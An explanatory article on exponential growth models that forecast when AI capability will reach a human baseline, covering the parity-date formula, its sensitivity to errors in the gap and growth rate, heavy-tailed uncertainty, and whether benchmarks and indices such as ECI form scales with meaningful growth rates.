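# Exponential growth models of AI capability and the date of parity with human intelligence

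## The model and the terms it needs

An exponential growth model of AI capability is a method of forecasting when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human intelligence. Forecasters represent AI capability as a single number, which they assume grows by the same proportion every year. They represent human ability as a second number, which stays fixed. The forecast is the date on which the first number reaches the second.

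A is the capability level, and the starting level, A0, is its value when the forecast begins. The human baseline, H, is the fixed value that stands for human ability on the same scale. The gap is H divided by A0, so a gap of 100 means the human baseline is a hundred times the starting level. The parity date is when A first equals H. The meaning of parity therefore depends on the scale. On a scale of computing speed, for instance, a machine that runs as fast as a brain has reached parity even if nobody has written a program that lets it hold a conversation.

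### Exponential growth

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, described exponential growth as multiplication by a constant factor in every unit of time, where ordinary growth adds a constant amount. Money in a savings account at a fixed rate of interest grows in this way. For capability the formula is

A(t) = A0·exp(rt)

Here t is the time since the start, r is the growth rate, and exp(rt) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power rt. At every moment A grows at a rate of r times its present size, so it gains more each year as it grows, but always in the same proportion. The time A takes to double, called the doubling time, is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by r. Because r is constant, the doubling time is too, so A takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 50 to 100.

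Suppose that A starts at 1, the human baseline is 100 and the doubling time is one year. The growth rate is then 0.693 per year. It is below 1, even though A grows by 100% over the year, because gains made early in the year also grow during the rest of it. A doubles each year to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and reaches 128 after seven years. The parity date comes after about 6.6 years, when A passes 100.

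After three years, capability has gained 7 points and stands at 8% of the human baseline. An observer who expects the average gain so far to continue would predict that the remaining 92 points will take another 39 years. In the model, they take 3.6 years. Kurzweil called the observer's approach the "intuitive linear" view, and thought it caused most long-range technology forecasts to greatly underestimate progress. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that the doubling will continue. The figure of 3.6 years depends entirely on that assumption, and three doublings are weak evidence for nearly four more.

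Forecasters usually plot such growth on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. Each doubling therefore adds the same height, and in the model each doubling takes the same time, so the curve becomes a straight line. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula also gives a straight line, ln A = ln A0 + rt, with slope r. The human baseline is a horizontal line, and parity is the point where the two lines cross. A curve that bends upward on this chart has a rising growth rate, and one that bends downward has a falling rate.

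### From Good to Kendiukhov

The idea that a machine could overtake people predates growth models of AI capability. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. His forecast, which did not come from an explicit growth model, failed.

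Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supplied equations and a series of milestones, one of them a machine with problem-solving capacity near a human's in the fields it was designed for. He thought the main bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take one to fifty years to develop, and he expected the human-level machine perhaps a decade or so after that. He used the exponential trend, a halving of computing costs every four years, mainly to estimate how soon such machines would become cheap and numerous.

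In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards, estimated how much a program would need to match the brain, and forecast that the first would reach the second in the 2020s. He had been making versions of this comparison since the early 1970s, as *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recounts. Kurzweil ran the same kind of calculation with a separate estimate of the brain's computing power and arrived at about 2023 for a $1,000 machine. Both men were forecasting only when the hardware would arrive, and Kurzweil stressed that hardware alone would not bring human levels of ability.

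Ihor Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, wrote the model down explicitly, as the first stage of a longer one. The equation for that stage is

dA = kIA dt

The improvement in AI over a short time dt is proportional to the present level of AI, A, and to the intelligence of the engineer who works on it, I, with k as the constant of proportionality. At this stage the engineer is human, so I is fixed at the human level and the growth rate, r = kI, is also constant.

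Unlike a line through past data, this gives a reason for the growth to be exponential. AI improves at a steady proportional rate because the intelligence of the people improving it stays constant. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) had already derived exponential growth in computer speed from steady additions to knowledge. It assumes that a constant number of people add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace, and that each addition multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor, as when one invention halves the work a task needs and another doubles what a chip can do.

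Both derivations rely on the strong condition that human effort stays constant. Kurzweil dropped it in a second version of the argument, in which spending on computing also grows exponentially and the growth rate therefore rises. Kendiukhov's equation offers a reason why the rate might stay constant, but the rate itself has to be measured. In the paper's worked example, capability is processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and the human level is 100 times the starting level. The doubling time fixes r at about 0.46 per year, and Kendiukhov chooses k so that kI equals that figure. Any other value of I would have worked with a different k. With these numbers, parity arrives after about ten years, a result Kendiukhov presented as an illustration.

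### Weak and strong singularity

Much of this literature concerns the "technological singularity". Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings of the phrase, including accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future. Kendiukhov uses only two: a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time.

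The parity date is a weak singularity, the moment when A reaches H and then exceeds it. Exponential growth can produce a weak singularity but never a strong one, because A remains finite at every date. In the example where A doubles every year, it reaches about 10^30 after a century. A strong singularity needs a growth rate that itself rises fast enough. The standard case is hyperbolic growth, in which the proportional growth rate rises with the level of A. If the first doubling takes four years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into eight years, and the formula gives an infinite A at the end of the eighth. Nobody in this debate needs to believe that AI capability will actually become infinite. Kendiukhov treated the infinity as a mathematical idealisation that marks a change of regime, and used it for the second stage of the model,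 in which AI replaces the human engineer.

A weakness of every parity forecast is that the date depends on how people measure machine intelligence and compare it with human intelligence. Kendiukhov preferred the strong definition because these choices hardly affect whether A passes the human level if A goes to infinity, since A then passes every finite value. A strong singularity therefore includes a weak one, but not the reverse. A forecaster who wants only the parity date must still choose a value for H.

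Parity does not depend on exponential growth either. Sandberg described a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year from a very low start and eventually passes it. Kendiukhov made the same point, and added that one can infer almost nothing about the date from exponential growth alone. If the gap is large enough, parity may lie beyond any time worth planning for, even if capability doubles regularly.

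### Three inputs and two assumptions

The forecast needs a starting level, a growth rate and a human baseline. The time to parity is the logarithm of the ratio of the human baseline to the starting level, divided by the growth rate. The first two inputs describe AI and are measurable in principle. The human baseline also requires a decision about which human ability counts. Good's machine had to surpass the cleverest person at everything, while Solomonoff's milestone required roughly one person's ability in a few fields. Forecasters who used these different baselines could agree on every measurement of AI and still disagree about the date.

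Behind the inputs stand two assumptions that the formula does not display. One is that a usable scale exists. Kendiukhov conceded that most measures of intelligence are qualitative, and that the quantitative ones are only correlates of what people mean by the word. The oldest candidate is computing speed, which engineers count in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), meaning additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers with a decimal point. Two newer candidates measure what AI systems can do:

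- A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%; Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the 50% version at the evaluation group METR.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for an AI model, which the research organisation Epoch AI infers statistically from the model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests.

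The type of scale determines whether such a number can have a growth rate. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful, as it is for weight or time. The claim that "capability doubles every year" makes sense only on a ratio scale. Sandberg's linear takeover shows why the scale matters, because the underlying machine intelligence grows linearly but looks exponential to human observers, who are more sensitive to differences near their own level.

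The other assumption is that the growth rate stays constant until parity. Moravec and Kurzweil both had evidence against it. On Moravec's logarithmic chart, the curve of computing power bent upward. Kurzweil found that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. If the rate keeps rising, parity will come sooner than a constant rate implies.

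A falling rate has the opposite effect. The usual model of it is the logistic curve, an S-shape that is almost impossible to tell from an exponential early on but later levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg gave the example of knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery leaves fewer to find and the remaining ones are harder. Parity comes later than the exponential forecast if the ceiling is above the human baseline, and never comes if the ceiling is below it.

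## The parity date as a formula, and how errors in its inputs move it

At the parity date, written t*, capability equals the human baseline:

H = A0·exp(rt*)

Dividing both sides by A0 puts the gap on the left: H/A0 = exp(rt*). The natural logarithm undoes the exponential, so ln(H/A0) = rt*. Dividing by r then gives

t* = ln(H/A0)/r

The date depends on the ratio of H to A0, so the unit of capability makes no difference. Switching from operations per second to trillions of operations per second, for example, divides both numbers by a trillion and leaves the date unchanged. If A0 is above H, the logarithm is negative and the formula puts parity in the past. If A0 is below H and r is zero or negative, capability never reaches H.

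The formula is easier to use in terms of doublings. The growth rate is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, so

t* = doubling time × log2(H/A0)

where log2(H/A0), the logarithm to base 2, is the number of doublings that fit into the gap. A gap of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, and a gap of a million is about 19.9. The larger gap takes only three times as long to close, although it is ten thousand times as big.

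### Kendiukhov's ten years

The first stage of Kendiukhov's model, dA = kIA dt with the engineer's intelligence I fixed, leads to the same formula. Dividing by A gives dA/A = kI dt, the proportional growth over a short time dt. Adding up these small steps from time 0 to time t gives ln A(t) − ln A(0) = kIt. Kendiukhov measures capability in multiples of its starting level, so A(0) = 1 and its logarithm is zero. That leaves

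A(t) = exp(kIt)

In these units the human level, I, is also the gap, which is 100 in Kendiukhov's example. The 18-month doubling time corresponds to an annual growth factor, R, of about 1.587. Its logarithm, 0.462, is the growth rate r, and parity comes after

t* = ln 100 / ln 1.587 = 4.605 / 0.462 ≈ 9.97 years

Kendiukhov counts from 2019, so the date is around 2029.

The figure of 100 is the ratio of the brain's computing speed to that of the supercomputer Summit. Kendiukhov put Summit at 10^17 FLOP/s and the brain at 10^19, the median of estimates that run from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25. The formula gives a parity date more than 17 years before 2019 for the lowest estimate, if the same trend is extended backwards, and about 40 years after 2019 for the highest.

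The speed used here for Summit is rounded. TOP500 (2019), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, listed it at 1.486 × 10^17 FLOP/s. With that figure, the gap is a factor of 67 and parity comes about ten months sooner.

The growth rate is more doubtful because it describes processors, while the starting level is the speed of a supercomputer, which also rises when builders add more processors. In November 2026 the fastest machine on the list was LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is 14.8 times Summit's speed seven years earlier. An 18-month doubling time would have produced a 25-fold increase. The actual doubling time was nearly 22 months, which gives an r of 0.385. If speed grows from LineShine's level at that slower rate, the fastest supercomputer would reach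 10^19 FLOP/s in late 2030, a year or two after Kendiukhov's date.

Two machines are too few to give a reliable growth rate. LineShine had already entered the list at the same speed in June (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026), and measuring growth only up to then shortens the doubling time to about 20 months.

### Why a good fit says little about k

Kendiukhov fits k to the observed growth rate, setting it to ln R/I, or about 0.0046, so k cancels out of the formula for the parity date. For the same reason, as Kendiukhov concedes, the equation's match with past growth doesn't test its premise that more intelligent engineers make AI improve faster. With I at 100, if growth depended on the square root of I instead, or on its square, a k of 0.046 or 0.000046 respectively would produce exactly the same curve, because the engineer's intelligence stays constant during this stage.

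When a forecaster revises I, the new parity date depends on whether they also refit k. Suppose a new estimate of the brain's speed raises I from 100 to 1,000. If the forecaster refits k, r stays at 0.462 and parity moves from 10 years to about 15. If the forecaster leaves k alone, the growth rate rises tenfold along with I, and parity comes after a year and a half. Parity comes sooner in the second case because the model then assumes that more intelligent humans improve AI faster. Refitting k is the right choice here, because the new estimate corrects a measurement of the brain and doesn't change the observed growth rate of AI.

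Evidence about how r depends on intelligence has to come from a period in which the engineers' ability changes. Kendiukhov thought such a period might begin before parity, if AI started to speed up its own development.

### Errors in the gap and errors in the rate

Kendiukhov calculates how far a tenfold error in the gap moves the date. The other sensitivities in this part are not in that paper but follow from the formula by algebra.

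If the true gap is m times the assumed one, its logarithm is larger by ln m, and the date moves by (ln m)/r. Underestimating the gap by a factor of two therefore delays parity by one doubling time. Underestimating it by a factor of ten delays parity by (ln 10)/r, or about 5 years when the doubling time is 18 months. The delay does not depend on the size of the gap, or on whether the forecaster set the human baseline too low or the starting level too high.

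The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on the same property in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He wrote that raising the estimate of the brain's computing speed tenfold would "merely" add three to five years to the date. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, and Bostrom used doubling times of 12 and 18 months, which give delays of about 3.3 and 5 years.

An error in the growth rate works differently, because t* is inversely proportional to r. In Kendiukhov's example, growth 20% faster than assumed brings parity 1.7 years earlier, after 8.3 years, while growth 20% slower delays it by 2.5 years, to 12.5. The asymmetry increases with the size of the error. Parity comes after 6.6 years if growth is 50% faster than assumed and after 19.9 years if it is 50% slower.

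A wrong rate also costs more when the gap is large, because the error applies to every doubling. Bostrom's inputs show this well. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and he considered two figures for the brain, 10^14 and 10^17. With the lower figure the formula gives the start of 2004 for a 12-month doubling time and the start of 2007 for an 18-month one, a difference of three years. With the higher figure it gives the end of 2013 and the end of 2021, a difference of eight. (Bostrom's own dates were 2004, 2008, 2015 and 2024, mostly a little later than the formula implies.)

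A small proportional error of d in the growth rate r moves the parity date by about d × ln(H/A0)/r, and an m-fold error in the gap H/A0 moves it by ln m/r. The two shifts are equal when m is the gap raised to the power d. For a gap of 100, misjudging the rate by 20% therefore moves the date about as much as misjudging the gap by a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5. The table assumes an 18-month doubling time.

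| Gap | Years to parity | Extra years if the gap is ten times larger | Extra years if growth is 20% slower | Error in the gap equivalent to a 20% error in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.6-fold |
| 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5-fold |
| 10,000 | 19.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.3-fold |
| 100 million | 39.9 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 40-fold |

A forecaster should worry mainly about where the human baseline is if they think AI is a few doublings short of it, and more about the growth rate if they think the gap is many orders of magnitude.

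### An error of 100,000-fold

Because the gap has only a weak effect on the date, even a forecaster who overestimated the level of AI by a factor of 100,000 would get the date wrong by less than 25 years. Kendiukhov concluded that, if the model's assumptions hold, the singularity is very probable within decades or centuries, whatever the exact value of I.

The arithmetic is correct. A 100,000-fold error is five orders of magnitude, each of which delays parity by 4.98 years. But closing the extra gap takes 16.6 more doublings, and the calculation assumes that each also takes 18 months.

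The growth rate of supercomputer speed has varied. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that the fastest machine had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which implies a doubling time of just under 13 months since 1997. At that rate, a 100,000-fold error delays parity by about 17 years, compared with 30 years at the rate between Summit and LineShine. If the doubling time lengthened to three years after the first ten years, the delay would be 50 years.

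Bostrom doubted that the trend in processor speed had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years. If the gap is 10 million-fold rather than 100-fold, an error of 100,000-fold, the forecast relies on that trend for 35 years. The larger gap also makes the parity date more sensitive to the growth rate. Growth 20% slower than assumed delays parity by almost nine years, compared with two and a half years for the smaller gap.

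*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, seems to contradict Kendiukhov. It describes the sensitivity of models that use the brain as a benchmark as "extreme", and finds that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can shift their predictions by decades. With a constant 18-month doubling time, however, moving the date by two decades takes a large error, about 10,000-fold. Both statements can be true if growth in the reviewed models is slower than in Kendiukhov's, or slows down later, because a small change in the gap can then move the date by many years.

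Kendiukhov regarded the final date as a lower bound, partly because the true gap is probably larger than 100 and partly because random fluctuations in growth could postpone it. The argument from fluctuations is weaker than it looks for the first stage. Fluctuations do make the typical path of A grow more slowly than the average over all possible paths, by half the square of the volatility (the standard deviation of a year's growth in ln A). But a forecaster who reads r off a logarithmic chart of past data has already measured the typical rate, so doesn't need to subtract this difference. By a standard result for random walks with a steady drift, the average time to parity is then still ln(H/A0)/r, and the fluctuations spread the date around that average. With a volatility of 0.3 and Kendiukhov's other numbers, the date has a standard deviation of about two years.

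### A human baseline that moves

Kendiukhov notes that most similar models set the growth of human intelligence to zero. Dropping that assumption takes one more line of algebra. If the human baseline starts at H0 and grows at a constant rate g, parity requires A0·exp(rt*) = H0·exp(gt*). Dividing by A0·exp(gt*) and taking logarithms gives

t* = ln(H0/A0)/(r − g)

AI closes the gap at a rate of r − g, where r is AI's growth rate and g is the baseline's. If g equals or exceeds r, AI never catches up with a baseline that starts higher.

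Slow human progress hardly affects the parity date while AI grows quickly. In Kendiukhov's example, a human baseline that rises by 1% a year delays parity from 10.0 years to 10.2. If AI's growth rate r were only 0.05, the same 1% would delay parity from 92 years to 115. The human growth rate g could be a sizeable fraction of r if the forecaster's baseline is the performance of people using AI tools, since they get better as the tools do. At g = 0.2, parity in Kendiukhov's example takes almost 18 years.

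*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models a different crossing that also depends on the difference between two rates. In the model, androids help build more androids while older ones retire, and their number catches up with the human population only if production exceeds retirement by a sufficient margin. The paper calculates the production rate needed for androids to equal humans in number by 2100. Over 4,096 combinations of inputs, the median required rate was 0.178 per year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.095 and 0.340. Because of that spread, according to the paper, no single crossover date should be treated as a robust forecast.

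The parity formula can be turned round in the same way. For parity within T years, AI needs a growth rate of at least

r = g + ln(H0/A0)/T

If the human baseline is fixed and parity is 20 years away, closing a 100-fold gap requires capability to double every three years, and closing a 10,000-fold gap requires it to double every 18 months. Calculating the required rate is useful because anyone can compare it with current growth without waiting for the parity date.

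### When growth may be close to zero

A forecaster who is unsure of r should spread probability over a range of values. The formula divides by r, so values near zero have an outsized effect on the resulting date.

Write L for ln(H/A0), and let p(r) be the probability density of the growth rate. For positive r, parity comes later than time t exactly when r is less than L/t. If t is large, the rates between zero and L/t form a narrow strip, and across it the density is close to its value at zero, p(0). The probability of a finite date beyond t is therefore

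P(t < t* < ∞) ≈ p(0)·L/t

If p(0) is positive, the probability that parity comes later than t falls only in proportion to 1/t, so a deadline ten times as far away has a tenth as much probability beyond it. The density of the date falls as 1/t². The mean date is the sum of each date multiplied by its density. Far out in the tail, that product falls as 1/t, and its sum over all later times grows without limit, so the parity date has no finite mean.

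*A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (2023) proves that if a variable has a continuous and positive density at zero, the density of its reciprocal falls as 1/x². *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (2018) applies when the gap is also uncertain. It cites the result that the ratio of two independent normal variables (variables that follow a bell curve) with positive means has no finite moments, including the mean. Neither paper is about AI, but their results apply to the parity date because it is a quotient.

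Suppose the gap is 100 and every growth rate between 0 and 0.924 is equally likely. The middle of that range is Kendiukhov's 0.462, so the median date is still 10 years away. But there is a 10% chance that parity takes more than 50 years, a 5% chance that it takes more than 100 and a 1% chance that it takes more than 500. Counting every date beyond 100 years as 100 gives an average of 20 years. Raising the cap to 1,000 years increases the average to 31, and raising it to a million increases it to 66. No cap gives the right answer, because the average grows without limit as the cap rises.

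This matters less if growth near zero is very improbable. If r is normally distributed around 0.462 with a standard deviation of 20% of that value, zero is five standard deviations away, and the chance that parity takes more than a century or never comes is a few in a million. With a standard deviation of 50% of the mean, the chance is 3.6%. Kwa and colleagues give a similar reason why their forecast of when AI will be able to complete month-long software tasks has an 80% interval only about two years wide. Their analysis puts little probability on a rate much slower than one doubling every eight months. Ruling out slow growth altogether also makes the mean time to parity finite. If every rate between 0.1 and 0.824 is equally likely, the median is still 10 years and the mean is 13.4.

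Reliability engineers face the same problem when they predict how long a product will take to wear out. *Experimental Designs for Accelerated Degradation Tests Based on Linear Mixed Effects Models* (2021) defines failure as the point when a product's wear reaches a threshold. Some products may never reach it, so the time to failure can be infinite. The paper therefore uses quantiles such as the median, which is the distance from the starting level to the threshold divided by the average slope.

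Psychologists use the formula for reaction times. *Influence of Coactors on Saccadic and Manual Responses* uses a model of eye movements in which a signal in the brain rises to a threshold at a rate that varies from trial to trial along a bell curve. Reaction times are skewed, but their reciprocals follow a bell curve and are easier to analyse. According to *Manual choice reaction times in the rate-domain*, measured eye-movement times fit this pattern closely except in the tails. AI forecasters could likewise quote medians and state their uncertainty about the rate before converting it into dates.

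In expert forecasts, the mean date can be much later than the median. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online version of a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2016, asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could enter any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers were enough to put the mean four decades after the median. The mean is therefore a poor summary of their views, as it is for dates calculated by dividing by an uncertain growth rate, though nothing indicates that the respondents calculated theirs that way.

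### When one fitted line supplies both inputs

The sensitivities above are for changes in one input at a time. In practice, forecasters often estimate both the starting level and the growth rate by fitting a single straight line to past values of ln A, so the errors in the two estimates are correlated.

A least-squares line always passes through the point defined by the average date and the average value of ln A, so an error in the slope tilts the line around that point. If the slope is too steep, the line is also too high at the latest date, where the forecast begins. The estimated growth rate is then too high and the estimated gap to parity too small, and both errors make the predicted parity date earlier. If the slope is too shallow, both errors reverse and the predicted date is later.

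Suppose that Kendiukhov's growth rate came from ten years of evenly spaced data ending in 2019. The average data point is then five years before 2019 and about 15 years before parity. If the true slope is 20% lower, those 15 years become 18.7, which puts parity 13.7 years after 2019. Lowering the rate by the same amount while holding the 2019 level fixed puts parity 12.5 years after 2019. The delay is 3.7 years instead of 2.5 because an error in the slope also causes an error in the 2019 level.

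A forecaster can avoid the complication by measuring from the average point:

t* = average date + (ln H − average ln A)/r

If the scatter around the line is independent and of equal size at every date, errors in the average level and in the slope are uncorrelated, so one can safely vary them separately. A related correlation can arise across products in reliability engineering, where *Optimal Time Plan in Accelerated Degradation Testing* (2021) allows for the possibility that units that start out more worn also wear faster.

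Some errors shift the whole trend line without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of AI models' time horizons and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. Tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in how hard they are for AI, so a sample that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's score. The researchers therefore trust the slope more than any one model's horizon. By the formula, a tenfold error common to all the horizons would move their dates by 3.3 doublings, or slightly under two years.

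The choice of starting point also affects Kwa and colleagues' forecast. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and one month of work is 167 hours, so the gap was a factor of 91. At 207 days per doubling, AI would close it around the end of 2028. Their central estimate was later, mid-2029, because their fitted line passes below o3, which was ahead of the long-run trend, and a lower starting level means a larger gap. If o3's lead was the beginning of faster growth rather than noise, r is higher, and this moves the date by more than the half-year difference from the choice of A0. With the growth rate of 2024 and 2025 alone, half of the probability falls in 2027 or earlier.

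## Whether AI capability can be put on a scale that has a growth rate

A growth rate is a percentage, and percentages are meaningful only on some scales. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they record. Statisticians now call these changes admissible transformations (*Statistics and Theory of Measurement*, 1996). An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the numbers in the same order. An interval scale allows multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a true zero, so it allows only multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting metres to feet.

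When a day warms from 10°C to 20°C, the temperature rises by 100% in Celsius, by 36% in Fahrenheit (from 50°F to 68°F), and by 3.5% on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. Only the Kelvin percentage is a fact about heat, because the other two depend on where people chose to put zero.

Exam marks are a harder case because the ratio between two students' marks depends on which questions are set. A student with 6 marks out of 10 has 50% more correct answers than a student with 4. If the teacher adds ten easy questions that both students get right, the marks become 16 and 14, and the lead shrinks to 14%, although neither student's knowledge has changed. The marks therefore do little more than rank the students by knowledge, and *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores among the ordinal scales. In a passage reproduced in Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations*, Stevens described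 the scales used for intelligence as ordinal ones "which try to approximate interval scales".

Calculating a doubling time requires a ratio scale, but calculating the parity date requires only an interval scale on which progress is a straight line. The formula t* = ln(H/A0)/r uses only the logarithm of capability. If a forecaster squares every capability value, ln(H/A0) and r both double, and the date stays the same. More generally, if a score rises in a straight line, the time to parity is the distance left divided by the distance covered per year, and the choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the result.

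### Walsh's objection

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objected that exponential growth in intelligence "depends entirely on the scale used to measure intelligence". If successive systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on one scale, they score 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale that takes the base-2 logarithm of those scores. Both scales put the systems in the same order, so someone who knows only the order has no reason to call the growth exponential rather than linear.

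Other changes of scale have even stronger effects. Walsh's example of hyperbolic growth is the function 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If capability A is instead measured as 1 − 1/A, which preserves the order, it rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at t = 1.

Walsh called the objection a quibble and assumed that intelligence has an "appropriate and reasonable" scale. In the paper, Walsh argued mainly against runaway growth but still expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

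The objection doesn't affect the definition of parity, which requires only that people and AI systems can be ranked in the same order. If f is any function that preserves order, AI capability A is at least the human level H exactly when f(A) is at least f(H). For example, an AI capability score that passes a human baseline of 50 does so at the same moment on a base-2 logarithmic scale, where the baseline is 5.64.

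To forecast that moment, the forecaster also has to find a scale on which past growth has a regular form and expect that form to continue. Here is an invented series of test scores for the best AI system at the start of each year, with a human baseline of 80.

| Year | Score | Gain in points | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 | | |
| 2024 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 2025 | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| 2026 | 36 | 6 | 20 |

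A straight line fitted to the scores rises by 5.3 points a year and reaches 80 in the spring of 2034, while one fitted to their logarithms implies growth of 21% a year and reaches 80 at the start of 2030. Each line accounts for more than 99% of the variation, so the fit gives almost no reason to prefer either. The choice of scale therefore changes the forecast by more than four years, although it has no effect on when the system will actually reach 80.

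Later scores would help decide between the straight line and the exponential. The straight line implies 41 points at the start of 2027 and the exponential 44, a difference that ordinary noise in a test could hide for a year or two.

Choosing the scale that makes past progress look straightest does not help with forecasting. Any record that keeps rising becomes a perfectly straight line when plotted against time if one replaces each score with the date AI reached it. But that scale has no values for scores AI has not yet reached, so it cannot produce a forecast.

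### Lewis's argument against the existing measures

*General capability* (Gregory Lewis, August 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI is a scale that has a growth rate. Inferring capability from a test score takes two steps, first from the score to the trait the test measures, then from that trait to what people care about. Even if both steps are imprecise, scores can still support claims about order, since a student with a higher mark is probably better at maths, but claims about the size of a difference need both steps to be almost exact.

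Ratios are meaningful for sprinting speed, where someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. A coach can also time a footballer's sprint precisely, but running twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as good at football.

A raw benchmark score of zero seldom means complete inability, and a score of 100% seldom means mastery. Between these extremes, the value of a percentage point varies with the task. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time may be as useless as one that is right half the time, while an AI system that makes scientific breakthroughs on 1% of its attempts could be transformative.

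Lizka Vaintrob makes a similar case in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, using FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems, which could come from a broad improvement in mathematics or from one new skill that solves 60 similar problems. It can also be unclear which of two systems is more capable. Vaintrob compares a system that solves about 40% of the easier problems and 20% of the hardest with another that solves 60% and 5%.

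Elo ratings, familiar from chess, do better. Leaving draws aside, the probability that player A beats player B is

P = 1/(1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

where S_A and S_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points gives about a 64% chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. Elo ratings are a logarithmic version of the strengths in the Bradley-Terry model, where the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. Those strengths form a true ratio scale. A player with a strength of zero always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against every opponent. A player who gains 400 Elo points a year therefore improves linearly in rating and tenfold a year in strength, which is Walsh's objection in a measure that people actually use.

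The same method works for benchmarks if one treats each question as an opponent. A model that answers half the questions correctly has odds of 1 to 1, and a model that answers a third has odds of 1 to 2, so the better model has twice the strength. By the same arithmetic, the student with 6 marks out of 10 is 2.25 times as strong as the student with 4.

Lewis accepts that this is a ratio scale but denies that it measures ability at maths. In a game, being good is nearly the same as being likely to win, but elsewhere the two can differ. If Alice is 10% more productive than Bob, an employer who can detect differences of 1% will almost always hire her, while one who notices only differences of 50% will hire either. The odds that Alice beats Bob to a job therefore depend on how perceptive the employer is, even though neither person's productivity changes.

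IQ scores have equal intervals only by convention. In a classical test, psychologists rank people by their total scores and fit the ranks to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the method defines them as equal. An IQ of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than average, because psychologists could have set the average at zero.

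A few measures are ratio scales, such as reaction time for people and prediction error for AI. The difficulty is relating the trait they measure to what people care about. Someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as clever, and a company can make an AI model respond faster by using more computing power without making it more intelligent. Computing speed, the scale that Moravec, Kurzweil and Kendiukhov used, has the same weakness. Walsh, adapting a point from the writer Vernor Vinge, argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

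### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI is an attempt to get an interval scale out of many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which borrows from item response theory, a branch of educational statistics for comparing students who have sat different exams. The central equation is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

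Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21.

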